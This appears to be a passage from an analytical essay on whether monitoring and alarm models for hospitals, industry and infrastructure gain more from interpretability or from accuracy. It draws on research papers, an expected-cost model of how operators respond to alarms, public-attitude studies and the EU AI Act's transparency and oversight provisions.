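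One method explains the deep network after training by splitting each signal into parts with a familiar meaning, such as average heart rate, heart-rate variability and sudden movements. An algorithm removes as many parts as it can without changing the network's output much, and the remaining parts form the explanation. On the seizure task, removing everything judged unimportant never reversed a decision. But removing the most important part reversed only 9.7% of decisions, and removing the top six reversed 38.2%. The network's decisions apparently depended on many parts, so a short list of reasons would leave out much of what it used.

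*INSHAPE* (2026) reports a better result for interpretability. Its model classifies a recording using short, characteristic stretches called shapelets, which a person can see on the trace. The model had the highest average accuracy among the methods tested on two large collections of time series. However, the tests used an interpretable variant of one of the main competing methods, so this was not a straightforward comparison with the best black-box models.

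In anomaly detection, very simple methods sometimes beat deep networks. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) included a baseline that an engineer could explain in one sentence, since it measures only how much recent readings vary. The baseline's average rank across the datasets was 4.00, where lower is better, compared with 5.13 for a sophisticated deep method. But the paper's own method, which adapts large, opaque networks already trained on many time series, did better than both, with average ranks of 3.77 and 2.13 using two such networks.

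Some of these benchmarks may be too easy to show what a complex model can add. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), a baseline that used the size of the raw signal as its anomaly score detected many anomalies. A spike is easy to find this way, but the failed cooler in the earlier pipe example is harder because each reading could be normal for a plant under heavier load.

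*INSHAPE* and the anomaly benchmarks compare models on existing data, without involving operators. They show that developers should test a simple model before assuming they need a complex one. They give no general figure for how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. The loss ranges from nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the signal and on how good the simple model is. ProtoPMed-EEG, the prototype model described earlier, was about as accurate as the black-box model it was compared with, but it reused most of that model's network.

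### Adding the explanation afterwards

Post hoc explanation leaves the black box's predictions unchanged, so it seems to avoid the trade-off between explanation and accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) makes this point but adds that methods that explain a model through a simpler stand-in may be less faithful to it.

*Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) presents its results as a challenge to the trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Its system predicts computer failures with 91–94% detection performance and adds several analyses to help engineers interpret the warnings. The paper compares this performance with 85–92% in earlier studies, but those studies used different data and tests. The analyses were added to the predictive model, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its accuracy. It matters more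 whether they describe the model correctly.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a predictor and compares its accuracy with the black box's to measure what is lost. In its tests, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model had 0.900, and the predictor built from explanations came close to the black box. The paper concludes that little is lost by using an accurate black box with explanations.

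That conclusion holds for predictive content, which is only part of what an operator needs. The paper acknowledges that an explanation that scattered this content over forty features would score well but be useless in practice. It also describes a programming error that reversed the sign of every LIME explanation during development. The team noticed the error and added an automatic test for it. If it had gone unnoticed in a control room, the model's warnings would have been unaffected, but every explanation would have reversed the direction of each feature's effect.

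Rudin objects that post hoc explanations leave engineers with two models to check instead of one. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the operator cannot tell whether the case in front of her is one where they disagree. Sensor data make this worse, because some explanation methods assume partly independent inputs. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of models that predict equipment failure, notes that this assumption is rarely realistic for a machine with many sensors. Simple approximations of a model are also most likely to misrepresent it where its decisions are complicated, and these may well be the cases in which an operator most wants help.

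Post hoc explanation does not reduce the model's accuracy, but its explanations may misrepresent how the model works. Kshirsagar writes in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that interpretable designs avoid this problem but restrict what a model can express. Which drawback is worse depends on how the operator uses the explanation.

### The case for tested accuracy

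In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that explanation can matter less than proven accuracy. Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium acts in mood disorders. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing account of why something should work is weaker evidence than a careful test showing that it does.

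The same reasoning applies to alarms. A nurse benefits more from a model that has correctly warned of sepsis in a good trial than from a less accurate one that explains its warnings with a plausible chart. Afroogh and colleagues similarly want domain experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would certify systems on that basis without making claims about what happens inside them.

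A model's accuracy can change between testing and clinical use. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-rays to make predictions. The word identified the type of equipment and gave no information about the patient's lungs, but it improved the network's predictions on the available data. A test at the same hospitals could have shown high accuracy, while an explanation could have revealed the shortcut. Testing at a hospital with different equipment could also have revealed the problem, though engineers might still have needed an explanation to find the cause.

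London's argument is strongest when researchers have tested a model where and how people will use it, which for a monitoring model means testing it with its operators. The AUC of the model alone does not establish that hospital patients will be safer, any more than laboratory results establish that a drug works. London's standard therefore leaves open whether the system under test should include an explanation. If operators respond better with one, the explanation contributes to the result that London wants to verify.

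### The accuracy of operator and model together

A simple calculation shows how a less accurate model can do better. Let *p* be the share of periods in which an event occurs. The model raises an alarm for a share *s* of events and a share *f* of uneventful periods. The operator acts on a share *a* of true alarms and a share *b* of false ones. A missed event costs *Cm* and a needless action costs *Cf*. The expected cost per period is

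cost = *p* · *Cm* · (1 − *s* · *a*) + (1 − *p*) · *Cf* · *f* · *b*.

The first term covers missed events. The model and operator catch an event only if the model raises an alarm and the operator acts on it, which happens with probability *s* · *a*. The second term covers uneventful periods in which the model raises an alarm and the operator acts on it. The formula assumes that the operator misses every event that the model does not flag and that acting on a true alarm always prevents the harm.

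If a black-box model detects 85% of events and operators act on 60% of its true alarms, they act on 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% of all events. An interpretable model that detects 80% of events will match this if operators act on about 64% of its true alarms (0.51 / 0.80 = 0.6375), so an increase of about four points in operator response makes up for a five-point loss in sensitivity.

But an explanation may also make false alarms more convincing. Suppose operators act on 75% of true alarms from the interpretable model, up from 60% with the black box, and on 55% of false alarms, up from 40%. Both models raise false alarms in 10% of uneventful periods, and events occur in 1% of periods. The table shows the results over 40,000 periods. Its last column assumes that a post hoc explanation of the black box changes operators' behaviour in the same way.

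| | Black box | Interpretable model | Black box with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 340 | 320 | 340 |
| Events caught, out of 400 | 204 | 240 | 255 |
| False alarms | 3,960 | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Needless actions | 1,584 | 2,178 | 2,178 |

Switching to the interpretable model catches 36 more events but causes 594 more needless actions, or 16.5 for each additional event. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than 16.5 times as much harm as a needless action. This is probably true in a hospital, where a miss may mean a death and a needless action may mean a bedside visit. It may not be true if the action is an emergency shutdown of a power station.

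The corresponding figure for the explained black box is 11.6. The black box catches 15 more events than the interpretable model, with the same number of needless actions. But this advantage depends on the post hoc explanation working as well as the interpretable model's own reasoning. An unfaithful explanation could lower *a* or raise *b*.

In this example, the operator barely improves at telling true alarms from false ones. Her *d′* rises only from 0.51 to 0.55, so most of the gain comes from her acting on alarms more readily. If the explanation had raised her response to true alarms to 75% but left her response to false ones at 40%, she would have caught the same 36 additional events with no extra needless actions. The interpretable model would then have been the better choice whatever weight was given to a miss.

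The cost ratio needed to justify switching to the interpretable model also depends on the event rate. At one event per 1,000 periods, with everything else the same, a miss would have to cost more than 166 times as much as a needless action. The required ratio falls as events become more common. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) compares models on 2,000 machines, of which 66 fail, and puts the cost of missing all the failures at $1.65 million, or $25,000 each. With that failure rate and the operator behaviour above, a miss would have to cost more than 4.9 times as much as a needless action, so the interpretable model would be worth using if a needless inspection cost less than about $5,100.

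In the benchmark, a model built on causes of failure performed slightly worse than the best conventional model, but it could identify the likely failure mechanism, so a maintenance team would know what to repair. The calculation above omits this benefit because it treats every action on a true alarm as equally effective. A correct explanation might help a team choose a better repair even if it does not change how often they respond.

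The formula also leaves out events that an operator notices without an alarm. If she notices 30% of the events that either model misses, the interpretable model needs a response rate of only 62% to match the black box. Operators also respond less after many false alarms, so *a* may fall as *f* rises. The formula also doesn't count the time it takes to read the explanation.

Developers can measure *s* and *f* on recorded data, but they need to observe operators to measure *a* and *b*. The TREWS study comes close to measuring *a* and *b*, since clinicians confirmed 71% of true sepsis alerts and about 25% of false ones. Those clinicians all had the explanation, though, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded without it. Doctors who used Prescience ranked patients less accurately than the model did alone, so a model's accuracy can overstate the accuracy of the people using it.

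### What the public would give up

Whether people prefer accuracy or explanation depends on the decision being made. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, and voted on which they preferred in four settings.

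Jurors favoured accuracy in the two healthcare settings, stroke and kidney transplantation, but valued explanation at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on people's lives and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation thought it would help people learn how to improve their prospects and help staff find bias.

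*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but under those same conditions they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. These findings are consistent because high stakes give people more reason to want both. Asking only whether patients want explanations would therefore overstate how much accuracy they would give up to get them.

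Both studies support putting accuracy first in hospital monitoring if there is a trade-off. They do not show that there is one, because the researchers set the levels of accuracy and explanation in advance. Rudin would presumably reply that jurors should also have had the option of a model that offered both accuracy and explanation. The participants were members of the public, and operators have different reasons for wanting an explanation. A nurse has to decide what to do when an alarm might be wrong, while a patient may care mainly that it is right.

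### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires transparency and accuracy from "high-risk" systems. It places the main duties on the provider, usually the developer, but also requires the organisation using the system to supervise it.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, describe how the system can help explain its output. A hospital can study these instructions before any alarm sounds, much like the information that the FDA recommends developers supply with the exempt software described earlier. The article does not explicitly require a separate explanation for each alarm.

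Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising a system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. A persuasive explanation could meet the demand for more information while making this bias worse, as in several of the experiments described earlier.

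Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act does not set a minimum AUC or hit rate.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, treats the monitoring systems in this field differently:

| System | Status under the Act as adopted |
|---|---|
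| Patient monitoring software | High-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body |
| Alarms in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | High-risk if the model is a safety component |
| Alarms in mines and paper mills | Not listed as critical infrastructure, but may qualify through product-safety law, such as that on machinery |
| Network intrusion detectors | A recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure |
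| Air traffic advice | Largely left to aviation law |

An anomaly detector at a power station is not automatically high-risk. A model that protects people or equipment from a dangerous fault is much more likely to count as high-risk than one that only forecasts efficiency.

The main duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The delay was partly meant to allow more time for the technical standards that providers will use to show compliance.

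The Act does not set a priority between accuracy and explanation. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance between them. This allows both an interpretable model with slightly lower sensitivity and a black-box model with good instructions and oversight. The FDA and EASA guidance discussed earlier also calls for usable information but does not specify how much of it developers may give up for greater accuracy. Kshirsagar notes that researchers have measures for explanation, robustness and uncertainty but no common benchmark that combines them, so standards bodies would have little basis for setting such a limit.

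In 2018, Rudin proposed a firmer rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The Act contains neither rule. The weaker one would be fairly easy to apply to monitoring models, and it would let a hospital or plant see how much accuracy the black box adds. To decide whether that difference matters, the buyer would still need to know how its operators respond to each model's alarms, which Articles 13 to 15 do not explicitly require a provider to measure.
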